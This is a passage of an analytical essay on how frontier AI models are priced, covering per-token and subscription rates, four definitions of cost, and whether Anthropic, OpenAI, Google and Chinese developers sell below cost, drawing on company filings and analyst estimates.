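# How frontier AI models should be priced: selling below cost, charging what buyers will pay, and the effects on access and safety

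## What AI companies sell and the different meanings of cost

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, the strongest ones on public sale come from three American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each company can charge less than its service costs to provide and cover the gap with investors' money or profits from another business. It can also charge roughly what the service costs, or as much as each buyer will pay. The choice affects who uses the models and how much money the companies have to build the next ones. It may also affect how much harm people do with the models and how hard the companies race each other, though both effects are disputed.

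### Selling by the token

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of roughly three to four characters. Customers who build software on a model connect to it through an API, an interface that lets their programs send text and receive text back, and the company bills them per million tokens. Output tokens (what the model writes) cost more than input tokens (what it reads). Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the market research firm PitchBook, attributes the difference to hardware. A model can read a whole prompt at once, but it writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the entire model from memory for each new token. Companies spread that expense by batching requests, so that one fetch serves many customers.

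Rolfes calls the gap between input and output prices "physics rather than a margin choice". This seems right about why output is priced higher, but less convincing about how much higher. In the July 2026 prices that Rolfes collected, output was priced at three times input on xAI's Grok 4.5, five times on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and six times on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By December the ratio was exactly five for every model in the table below, large or small, which hardware alone would be unlikely to produce.

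The table gives list prices, meaning published rates before any discount, as of early December 2026. The Claude figures are from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon figures are from Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*, and the Argon figure is from Faisal's *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (2026). Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) report the same rates for the two GPT-6.2 models. The GPT-6 Luna figure is from OpenAI's price page as it stood in late September.

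| Company | Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | A task of 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.96 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.48 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.24 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $0.96 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.24 |
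| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.012 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.48 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.48 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $0.15 | $15 | $0.36 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input and output prices, and so did their predecessors, at $10 and $50. Two companies with different models are unlikely to have identical costs, so they probably set these prices partly by watching each other. Temporary offers can mislead anyone comparing prices. Google's Carbon and Argon cost half as much until 30 November, when their introductory rates ended, and Anthropic warns in its rate card that a promotional price "is not a list price".

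Few large customers pay the normal price for everything, and the biggest saving usually comes from cached input. A program working through a long job sends the model the same growing conversation at each step. The company can store the processed text and reuse it. On most models, Anthropic charges a quarter more than the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and a tenth of the normal price each time the program reuses it. On Fable 5.2, each reuse costs a fortieth of the normal price. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the session costs about 43 cents.

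Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sell batch processing at half price to customers who can wait for results. Anthropic and OpenAI charge double the standard rate for faster service, and Google charges 1.8 times the standard rate for its priority tier. In its September prices for the GPT-6 models, OpenAI charged twice the standard input rate and 1.5 times the standard output rate for long prompts, whereas Anthropic charges the same rate up to a million tokens on most of its current models.

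### Subscriptions, business seats and free tiers

Most individuals pay a flat monthly fee to use a model up to some limit, and never see a token price. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200. Max allows five times as much use as Pro, and Ultra ten times as much per week. Pro and Max have limits for every five-hour window and for every week. OpenAI has plans at the same three prices.

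The amount of use a subscription fee buys is hard to measure. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, measured it for the research firm SemiAnalysis by sending prompts heavy in one type of token and watching how far the usage meter moved. They describe the fee as buying a hidden stock of credits, which each model uses up at its own rate for each type of token. Those rates can be far out of proportion to API prices, so the same $200 plan is worth different amounts to someone who writes long documents on one model and someone who runs coding agents on another. The companies can also change the rates without announcing it. OpenAI recently halved the allowance on its $200 plan and removed the comparisons between plans from its pricing page.

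Subscribers pay nothing extra for each question until they reach their usage limit, so they have no reason to economise. Their cost per task depends on utilisation, the share of the allowance they use. At Opus 5.5's list price, a task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens costs 48 cents. Someone on a $20 monthly plan who runs ten such tasks in a month pays $2 for each, so buying tokens would be cheaper. The plan becomes cheaper at 42 tasks a month, if its limits allow that many.

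Some plans also combine a subscription with metered use. Anthropic's Pro subscribers can use Fable only by buying usage credits on top of the fee, while Max subscribers can spend up to half their weekly limit on it. In August 2026, ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a page that tracks Anthropic's prices, listed two plans for companies: Team, at $25 or $125 a seat per month with usage limits, and Enterprise, at $20 a seat per month plus all usage at API rates. OpenAI's rate card for metered use of ChatGPT listed the same $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra as the API. An employer on metered terms like these pays in full for heavy users' usage, and the seat fee is mostly a charge for administration and security features.

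Companies benefit from free tiers in ways other than charging users. Google gives developers free tokens on some of its models and uses what they send to improve its products, which it does not do with paying customers' content. Carbon and Neon are not on the free tier. Anthropic offers free chat with tight limits. Rolfes notes that advertising pays for Meta's free service. Working out whether a free tier loses money would require putting a value on the data, the advertising and the users who later subscribe.

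A model's price also doesn't determine who may use it. Anthropic's rate card lists Claude Mythos 5.1, which only a limited set of customers could use, at $10 and $50 per million tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.1 cost the same and was on general sale. Mythos was under gated access, which means the company limits a model to approved users, whatever others would pay.

### The cost of a finished task

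Buyers purchase tokens to get finished work, so Rolfes proposes comparing models by their cost per completed task. This is the price of one attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts a model needs to reach a fixed standard of quality. Rolfes's reference task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, an attempt costs $0.48, half for input and half for output. At $10 and $50, the price of the top Anthropic and OpenAI models until this autumn, it costs $1.20.

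Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier attempts. The buyer pays *c* for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to try again. The expected total cost *C* therefore satisfies *C* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*C*, so *C* = *c*/*p*. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average.

The more expensive model costs 2.5 times as much per attempt in this example, so it is cheaper per finished task only if it succeeds more than 2.5 times as often. This can happen on hard tasks. If the cheap model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the expensive one on 90%, a finished task costs $1.60 with the cheap model and $1.33 with the expensive one. But if the cheap model succeeds more than 40% of the time, the expensive one has higher token costs per finished task even if it never fails. With success rates of 75% for the cheap model and 90% for the expensive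 one, a finished task costs $0.64 and $1.33 respectively.

A failed attempt also costs staff time, because someone has to notice that the work is wrong and start it again. Rolfes estimates this cost at $17 per failure, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. If a failure costs *F*, the expected cost per finished task becomes (*c* + *F*(1 − *p*))/*p*. With success rates of 75% for the cheap model and 90% for the expensive one, a finished task now costs $6.31 with the cheap model and $3.22 with the expensive one. The expensive model costs less per finished task whenever a failure costs more than $3.12. If the success rates are 85% and 90%, that threshold rises to $11.76. A failure may cost well below either threshold for a buyer whose software checks the work automatically, but it will usually cost a law firm well above both.

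Using July's prices, Rolfes applied this method to argue that Claude Opus 4.8 finished the reference task for $2.56, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, whose prices are much lower, took $5.83. The arithmetic is correct, but the success rates, 90% for Opus and 75% for Muse Spark, are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out at $2.62 with an assumed success rate of 88%. Rolfes concedes that Gemini would be the cheapest of all if it matched Opus's reliability, so which model ranks first depends on a difference of two percentage points between assumed rates.

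The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. But a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, because some tasks are harder for it than others. Suppose the cheap model always succeeds on half of a buyer's tasks and succeeds only one time in ten on the rest. Its average success rate on a first attempt is 55%, so the formula gives $0.48/0.55, or $0.87 per task. In fact, the easy tasks need one attempt and the hard ones need ten on average, so the average task takes 5.5 attempts and costs $2.64. An expensive model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task costs $1.33 per task, so it is much the better choice on token costs alone, even though the formula makes it look much worse.

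Rolfes concludes that correlated failures widen the advantage of premium models. This is plausible but doesn't always follow. If the expensive model's failures are also concentrated in tasks it can hardly ever do, its costs rise in the same way. Buyers can also combine models. In the example above, the buyer could try the cheap model once on every task and send the 45% that fail to the expensive model. That costs $0.48 plus 45% of $1.33, or $1.08 per task, which is less than using either model alone. But it produces more failures, so it saves money only when each failure costs less than about 65 cents to detect.

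Both formulas hold the number of tokens fixed, but models differ greatly in how many they use, partly because the billed tokens include text that a model generates while reasoning, before it answers. Willison, a programmer, asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than on the previous Astra. The cost of the drawing fell from 18.37 to 11.55 cents at the "high" effort setting but rose 40%, from 63.21 to 88.71 cents, at "max". These are single drawings, and another run might come out differently.

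When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it argued that customers should look at cost per task, because it had trained the model to finish work with fewer tokens and fewer retries. In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. The two models have the same input and output prices, so nearly all of that twentyfold difference must come from how many tokens they used. OpenAI chose the test, and the ratio may differ on other work, but even a much smaller gap would matter more to a buyer than most differences in list price.

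### Four meanings of cost

Whether a company sells "below cost" depends on which definition of cost one uses, and people who disagree about it often use different definitions.

Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more request. If the chips are running and have spare capacity, the request joins a batch that the company was going to process anyway, and the extra cost is little more than electricity. If the chips are full, the company has to add machines or make somebody wait, and marginal cost rises sharply.

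The average cost of serving is the total cost of serving customers, including chips, power and support, divided by the number of tokens served. Rolfes's estimate of $6 to $8 per million output tokens for a frontier model is an average cost. Average cost falls when the machines are busier, because the company pays for them even when they are idle. Companies use it to calculate gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

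Full cost also includes a share of spending on training, research, staff and capacity. The company spends most of the training money before the first sale, and the amount does not grow with the number of requests. Accountants could reasonably reach very different figures for the training cost per token, because it depends on how many tokens the company eventually sells and how long it assumes the model will remain useful.

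Opportunity cost is what the same chips would have earned in their best alternative use, such as serving another customer or training the next model. It matters most when a company can't buy more chips. Rolfes estimates that buyers have already claimed about 98% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Megalaa and colleagues roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of the computing power that serves customers. At 40%, the remaining 60% of computing power brings in 90% of revenue, so a unit of computing earns about six times as much there. A chip that serves subscribers therefore has a high opportunity cost as long as additional API customers would pay today's prices. If there are no such customers, the chip would otherwise sit idle, and its opportunity cost is close to zero.

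An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A company sells 100 million units a year at $10 each, where a unit is a million tokens.

| Measure | What it counts | Cost per unit | The $10 price is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | Electricity for one more unit, on chips with room | $2 | above cost |
| Average cost of serving | $600 million a year for chips, power and support | $6 | above cost |
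| Full cost | The same, plus $800 million a year for training, research and staff | $14 | below cost |
| Opportunity cost, when chips are full | Another customer would pay $12 for the same chip time | $12 | below cost |

This company has a gross margin of 40% and loses $400 million a year. Its managers would be right to tell investors that it makes money on every token, but a rival would also be right that it sells below cost. If the company sold twice as many units next year at the same price, and serving each one still cost $6, full cost per unit would fall to $10, which equals the price, and the loss would disappear.

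A half-price batch service at $5 would be priced below the average cost of serving, but at night, when the chips have spare capacity, each sale would still bring in $3 more than it adds to costs. A price below one of these measures therefore doesn't prove that the company is losing money on the sale. A claim of below-cost pricing has no definite meaning unless it states which measure of cost the price is below. Marginal cost is the measure for deciding whether to accept one more sale on idle chips, and full cost is the measure for judging whether the company could survive without outside money.

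Subscriptions also make it easy to confuse cost with list price. Megalaa and colleagues call the plans "highly subsidized" and value them by what the same tokens would cost through the API. That comparison is right for a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the company is selling below cost. Suppose the invented company also offers a $200 plan, and a subscriber uses tokens with a list price of $300. Serving them costs the company $180, so it still earns $20. Serving a subscriber who used $1,000 worth would cost $600, but the plan as a whole might still cover its serving costs if most subscribers used very little.

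### Extraction

Extraction means setting prices to capture as much as possible of what the product is worth to each buyer. It differs from charging more than cost because the company bases its prices on that value rather than on its own expenses.

Suppose a model does a job worth $5 to a student and $500 to a law firm, and serving either of them costs $1. A company that charges both $2 makes $1 on each sale, leaving the student $3 better off and the law firm $498 better off. A company that wanted to extract as much as possible would charge the student just under $5 and the law firm just under $500. This is price discrimination, which means charging buyers different amounts for reasons other than differences in cost. If the company had to set a single price, it would earn the most by charging just under $500, and the student would go without. Competition limits these prices. If a rival will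 do the law firm's job equally well for $50, the firm won't pay much more than $50.

A company can also practice extraction and still lose money. If the model in this example had cost $600 to train, the company could charge its two customers nearly all of the $505 that the job is worth to them, spend $2 on serving them, and still lose about $97. A large loss is therefore weak evidence that a company is holding its prices down for its customers' benefit. A company that only wanted to recover its training costs would also need a high gross margin, so a high margin is equally weak evidence of extraction. Better evidence of extraction would be a price that rises with what the buyer stands to gain while the cost of serving that buyer stays the same.

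## Whether frontier models are sold below cost today

Whether frontier models are sold below cost depends on the product and on which costs are counted. Anthropic almost certainly sells API tokens for more than it spends on serving them. Its subscriptions may well cover their serving costs as a group, although the heaviest users cost far more than they pay. Free users pay nothing, so any return from them must come from another source. After training, research and staff costs, Anthropic has come close to breaking even in 2026, while OpenAI's 2025 operating loss exceeded its revenue. Outsiders know much less about Google and the Chinese developers.

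### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added unaudited third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. The figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, and from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The approximate figures are calculated from totals and ratios in the filing.

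| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of that expense | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.731 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 | loss of about $1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.555 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 | profit of $974 million |
| Third | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $1.72 | loss of $567 million |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including training, research and staff, so it is the closest measure in the accounts of whether revenue covers full cost. Anthropic's revenue covered these costs in the second quarter, with an operating margin of 8%, and fell slightly short in the third. This measure is somewhat harsh on a growing company, because American accounting rules generally charge research to the quarter in which it happens. The cost of developing models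 that Anthropic will sell to more customers next year is therefore counted against this year's revenue.

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, which are unrelated to the cost of producing tokens, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

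The short-term compute is more relevant. If it cost just 13% more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract, the premium alone was larger than the loss. The purchase is also rare evidence of marginal cost when a company's chips are fully used, since Anthropic had to pay more than its usual rate to get extra capacity quickly. But some of that capacity may have gone to training, so the purchase can't be converted into a cost per token.

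According to Sacra, Anthropic also estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is slightly more than the operating loss. But the lower prices presumably increased usage somewhat, so Anthropic would not necessarily have made a profit without the cuts.

The accounts also show a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, which has very little to do with selling models. About $94 billion comes from convertible notes and similar instruments that give investors a claim on Anthropic's shares. Those claims became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

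Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the net loss for this reason and calls Anthropic profitable, pointing to $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Calling it profitable goes too far, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months. Part of the difference is share-based pay, which uses no cash but is still a cost to the company's owners. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the half-year, which also excludes share-based pay.

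### Margin estimates of 44% and 85%

Anthropic keeps 52% of its revenue after paying for compute if it takes in $2.08 for each dollar of compute, and 42% if it takes in $1.72, the two ratios in the table. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that this compute expense includes the cost of training new models. A gross margin counts only the direct cost of serving customers, so these percentages are not gross margins.

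If compute is the only direct cost, a share *s* of the compute bill goes on serving customers, and revenue is *r* times the whole bill, then the gross margin is 1 − *s*/*r*. If half the bill went on serving, the margin would have been 76% in the second quarter and 71% in the third. The figures of 52% and 42% are the margins when *s* is 1, so the true gross margin is higher unless other direct costs, such as customer support, are large. Revenue per dollar of compute can also fall without any change in the cost of serving each customer, for example if Anthropic rents more chips for a training run.

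*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo's article in The Information, a news site, about the filing, gives a much higher figure in its headline without defining it there. The figure can't be the operating margin, which was 8% at best, or the share of revenue left after all compute. If it is the gross margin on serving customers, serving cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, or about 31% of the second-quarter compute bill. That is possible for a company that trains models on this scale. But the figure could also be the margin on one part of the business, such as paid API use, excluding free users. Without a definition, it is not good evidence about Anthropic's gross margin.

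PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a June research note, estimated the company's gross margin at about 44%. PitchBook inferred this from compute data before the S-1 was public. The investing site INDmoney appears to give the same number, citing press reports that Anthropic spent 71 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second, which would leave 44 cents.

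INDmoney seems wrong to describe these as the costs of answering prompts. The accounts imply that Anthropic's entire compute bill, including training, was about 72 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, so the 71 cents in the press reports must already have included training. If PitchBook worked from the same data, its 44% is a margin after all compute costs and understates the gross margin. It was also too low for the second quarter, when Anthropic kept 52 cents of each dollar of revenue.

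The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. If a company spends 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, including 15 cents on serving customers, it has 44% of its revenue left after all compute and a gross margin of 85%, which subtracts only the cost of serving customers.

### API use

We can judge whether Anthropic sells its API below cost without knowing how the company divides its compute between training and serving. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion, according to Sacra. Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure was $18.8 billion, including the cost of training models and serving subscribers and free users. Even if that whole bill were charged against the revenue from usage-based customers, 28% of the revenue would be left. Since these customers use only part of the compute, the real margin on serving them must be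 a good deal higher.

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the company doesn't disclose how much it pays these three firms or earns through them. If the reported revenue includes commissions that the cloud companies keep, Anthropic receives less than the reported figure. But the commissions would have to be roughly half of all marketplace sales to use up the $7.5 billion left over, which seems very unlikely.

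This is an average, so some individual sales could still be below cost. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, presumably on negotiated terms, and one of those contracts could lose money. But Anthropic could discount its list prices a fair amount and still cover the cost of serving the models. Rolfes estimates that serving a million output tokens costs $6 to $8, which is 30% to 40% of the price on Opus 5.5 and 15% to 20% of the price on Fable 5.2. Even the half-price batch rate on Opus, $10, is above that estimate.

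No comparable calculation exists for OpenAI because its 2026 API revenue and compute bill are not public. It charges the same prices as Anthropic for its top model, so it probably also sells API tokens above serving cost, unless its costs are several times higher.

### What a $200 subscription costs to serve

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis tested how much use subscribers could get from their plans. According to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*, the firm ran long coding and agent tasks until it hit the weekly limits, then priced the tokens at standard API rates. Over a month, a $200 Claude plan could yield about $8,000 of use at those rates, and a $200 ChatGPT plan as much as $14,000.

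TechSpot's title mistakes OpenAI's API price for its cost. Break-even figures from SemiAnalysis imply that serving costs about a quarter of the list price. SemiAnalysis calculated that Anthropic's $200 plan reaches zero gross margin when subscribers use about 10% of their allowance, which is worth $8,000 at list price. At that point, serving $800 of use costs as much as the $200 fee. OpenAI's $200 plan breaks even at 5.7% of a $14,000 allowance, which is also about $800 of use.

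A subscription breaks even at a utilisation of *F*/(*kV*), where *F* is the monthly fee, *V* is the list price of a fully used allowance and *k* is serving cost as a fraction of list price. SemiAnalysis probably assumed a 75% margin on API prices for both Anthropic and OpenAI and calculated the break-even points from that, because the two companies have different models and chip suppliers and are unlikely to both have a *k* of exactly a quarter. The tests measured *V* but not serving cost. The table shows how much the results depend on *k*.

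| Serving cost as a share of list price | Cost of serving a fully used $200 Claude plan | Break-even utilisation | Cost of serving a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,200 | 16.7% | $2,100 | 9.5% |
| 25% | $2,000 | 10% | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| 50% | $4,000 | 5% | $7,000 | 2.9% |

In every row, the company loses a lot of money on a subscriber who uses the plan's full allowance. If serving the model costs a quarter of list price, the loss is $1,800 a month on the Claude plan and $3,300 on the ChatGPT plan. These subsidies are large, but much smaller than the $7,800 and $13,800 calculated by assuming that serving costs the full list price.

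SemiAnalysis estimated that the $20 and $100 plans lost money once a subscriber used more than about 20% of the allowance at Anthropic, or 11.4% at OpenAI. The break-even points on the $200 plans were half as high because, in June, those plans offered four times as much use as the $100 plans for twice the price.

### Light users

Whether a plan makes money depends on what its average subscriber costs to serve, and many subscribers use very little. Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month for a plan, and serving someone who uses the full allowance costs $2,000 a month. Ninety of them use 5% of the allowance and cost $100 each. The other ten use half of it and cost $1,000 each. The company collects $20,000 and spends $19,000 on serving them, so the plan covers its serving costs, although the ten heavy users pay only a fifth of what they cost.

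A small rise in usage would make the plan unprofitable. If five of the light users start running coding agents all day and join the heavy group, average utilisation rises only from 9.5% to 11.75%, but the cost rises to $23,500 and the plan loses $3,500 a month. Agents make this more likely because they can keep using tokens while the subscriber is asleep. TechSpot notes that agents can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt.

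Light users are probably more common on the $20 plans. Few people would pay $200 a month unless they expected to use a lot, and those who end up using little can move to a cheaper plan. Losses therefore seem most likely on the expensive plans, which had the lowest break-even points and probably attract the heaviest users. Average utilisation by plan would settle the question, but neither company publishes it.

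The allowances change quickly. In October, Megalaa and colleagues replaced the June test with their finer method, which measures one type of token at a time and separates fresh input, input written to the cache, and input read from it. They also kept the prompts short enough to avoid the higher rates that some models have for long ones.

Cached input is treated separately, so a plan that counted it very lightly would be generous to someone running long agent sessions, which read the same text repeatedly, but ordinary for someone asking short questions. The June totals of $8,000 and $14,000 therefore apply only to the mix of tokens in SemiAnalysis's coding and agent tasks.

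In June, the ChatGPT plan offered 1.75 times as much use as the Claude plan. By October, Megalaa and colleagues found that Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's. OpenAI had halved the allowance on its $200 plan, but that alone would have left the two plans roughly level, at $7,000 of use for ChatGPT and $8,000 for Claude. The rest of the reversal must come from new models, changes in how fast each model uses up the allowance, or differences between the tests. June's break-even points are probably out of date for the same reasons. With half the allowance and the same serving costs, OpenAI's $200 plan would break even at 11.4% rather than 5.7%.

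### Whether subscriptions cover their costs as a group

According to Sacra's figures from the filing, subscriptions brought Anthropic $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of its revenue. Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the share at 10%, but call their numbers rough.

The difference in dates doesn't explain this. If subscriptions had fallen to 10% of revenue by the third quarter, they would have brought in about $1.7 billion that quarter, down from an average of $2.6 billion in the previous two. It would be very odd for subscription revenue to fall by a third while total revenue grew by 47%. The filing may count business seats that SemiAnalysis leaves out, or SemiAnalysis's estimate may be too low. For revenue, the filing is the better source, because Anthropic knows what its customers paid and faces legal liability if it misstates the figure.

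The disagreement affects whether subscriptions lose money. If Anthropic's entire compute bill of $18.8 billion had gone on serving, the 40% share that Megalaa and colleagues attribute to subscribers would have cost $7.5 billion, more than the $6.9 billion that subscribers paid according to the filing. But a substantial part of the bill went on training. With the filing's figure, subscriptions cover their serving compute if less than about 92% of the bill goes on serving. With SemiAnalysis's figure of 10%, or $3.3 billion, they do so only if serving takes less than 44%.

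Combining revenue from one source with compute from another is risky. If SemiAnalysis underestimated revenue because it missed half the subscribers, it also missed the compute they use. Doubling the number of subscribers would raise their share of serving compute from 40% to about 57%, and subscriptions would then cover their costs only if serving took less than 64% of the compute bill. It still seems more likely than not that serving takes less than that, given how much Anthropic spends on training. If the 85% margin in Palazzolo's headline is a gross margin for the whole company, subscriptions cover their costs easily in all these cases.

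Even if subscriptions cover their costs, they earn much less per unit of computing than the API does. Subscriptions bring in 21% of revenue according to the filing and use 40% of serving compute according to SemiAnalysis, so the API earns about two and a half times as much per unit. Using SemiAnalysis's revenue share of 10% instead would put the ratio at six. OpenAI is more exposed to subscription costs than Anthropic because subscriptions make up a larger part of its revenue.

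### Free users

Free users pay less than cost by any measure, except when chips would otherwise be idle and serving one more person costs almost nothing. The size of the loss depends heavily on which model the company provides. If a free user sent 100 messages a month, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, this usage would cost 4.5 cents a month at list price on GPT-6 Luna and $3.60 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

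Sacra estimates that more than a billion people, including paying subscribers, use ChatGPT each week. At list price, the monthly bill for a billion users like the one in the example would be $45 million on Luna and $3.6 billion on Astra. If serving costs a quarter of list price, the company would spend about $11 million or $900 million. A company can therefore afford a free tier of this size if it gives most people a small model, but free access to its best model would be very expensive.

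Advertising can recover part of the cost. OpenAI has begun testing adverts in ChatGPT's free tier and low-priced Go plan. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of adverts, so it has to recover the cost of serving free users in some other way, such as by turning some of them into subscribers.

Free use also makes gross margins harder to compare. The Information reported that some AI startups count part of their spending on running models as marketing instead of as a cost of sales. This raises their gross margins without changing their total losses. For example, a company with $100 million of revenue might spend $30 million serving paying customers and $20 million serving free users. Its gross margin would be 50% if it counted both as costs of sales, but 70% if it counted the spending on free users as marketing.

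The Information's example was Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models as well as its own. Cursor had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January, so it spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. A model developer can therefore sell tokens at a profit while a reseller sells them below cost. In that case, the reseller's investors are subsidizing programmers' access to the frontier model.

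### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show a much larger gap than Anthropic's for 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the writer Ed Zitron reported figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion, and its net loss was $60.4 billion. Its customers therefore paid less than 40% of its full cost.

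Most of the gap seems to come from research, training and other spending that does not depend on the number of requests. The Synthesis AI's *The Margin*, a newsletter article, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 40% in 2024 and about 33% in early 2026. These figures are second-hand, and the article does not explain how OpenAI accounts for free users. If the 2025 margin was in that range, serving customers cost about $8 billion to $9 billion, and OpenAI would have lost roughly $12 billion to $13 billion even if serving them had cost nothing.

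A gross margin of 33% means that OpenAI's total revenue covers the cost of serving its users. It is far below the 75% margin that SemiAnalysis appears to assume for OpenAI's API prices. Both figures could be right if OpenAI makes a large profit on API customers and spends much of that profit serving free users and heavily used subscriptions. Alternatively, SemiAnalysis may have assumed too high a margin, in which case subscriptions would start to lose money at even lower utilisation than it calculated.

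The Synthesis AI attributes the falling margin to models becoming more complex faster than they become cheaper to run, and reports that OpenAI's serving costs quadrupled in a year. But rising total costs lower the margin only if revenue grows more slowly. More free users, or subscribers moving from short questions to long agent tasks, would also reduce the margin, even if every token became cheaper to serve. The company's overall gross margin isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

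### Google and the Chinese developers

Google reports no separate profit or loss for Gemini. It trains and runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres, which Sacra thinks can make them cheaper to serve. This gives some reason to expect that Google's costs are no higher than its rivals', but it is not evidence that Google earns a margin. Google's introductory rates on Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon were half of today's list prices. Those rates would have been well above serving cost if serving these models costs a quarter of the current list price, but below it if serving costs 60% of that price.

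Hosting companies' prices offer an indirect way to estimate serving costs for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Both release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so other companies can sell access to them. Fireworks, an American company, offers Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Such a host pays for the chips that run the model but not for its training. If several hosts compete and stay in business without outside money, their prices must at least cover serving costs. A developer that charged about the same would then probably be covering its own serving costs too, though not necessarily the cost of training.

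Rolfes casts doubt on that condition in an account of the price war, arguing that the lowest token prices are below serving cost and that private lenders, a market of roughly $3.5 trillion, fund the difference. That figure covers the whole lending market, so it doesn't indicate the size of any subsidy. If Rolfes is right, the hosts' prices could also be below cost, and a developer that matched them could be losing money on every token. Testing this would require figures for what DeepSeek, Moonshot or the hosts spend on serving, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has public accounts comparable to Anthropic's.

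## Selling below cost on purpose

Companies that deliberately sell below cost expect to get the money back, and four common practices differ mainly in where it comes from.

A company that sells a loss leader makes up the loss on other products. A supermarket sells cheap milk because people who come in for milk also buy other groceries at full price. An AI company can give away a chatbot because some users will later ask their employers for paid accounts.

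An introductory price is one that later rises for the same buyers and the same product. Google's half-price Gemini rates, which ended on 30 November, were introductory, and so were the extra credits in GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft coding assistant that runs on several companies' models. According to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026), the monthly usage included with each seat fell in September from $30 to $19 for Business and from $70 to $39 for Enterprise, after a summer at the higher amounts, while seat prices stayed the same. An introductory price can be above cost, as Google's may have been.

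In a cross-subsidy, one group of customers pays more than it costs to serve, and the surplus covers the losses on another group. Light subscribers can subsidize heavy ones this way, and paying customers can subsidize free users. Google could also cover any losses on Gemini with profits from search.

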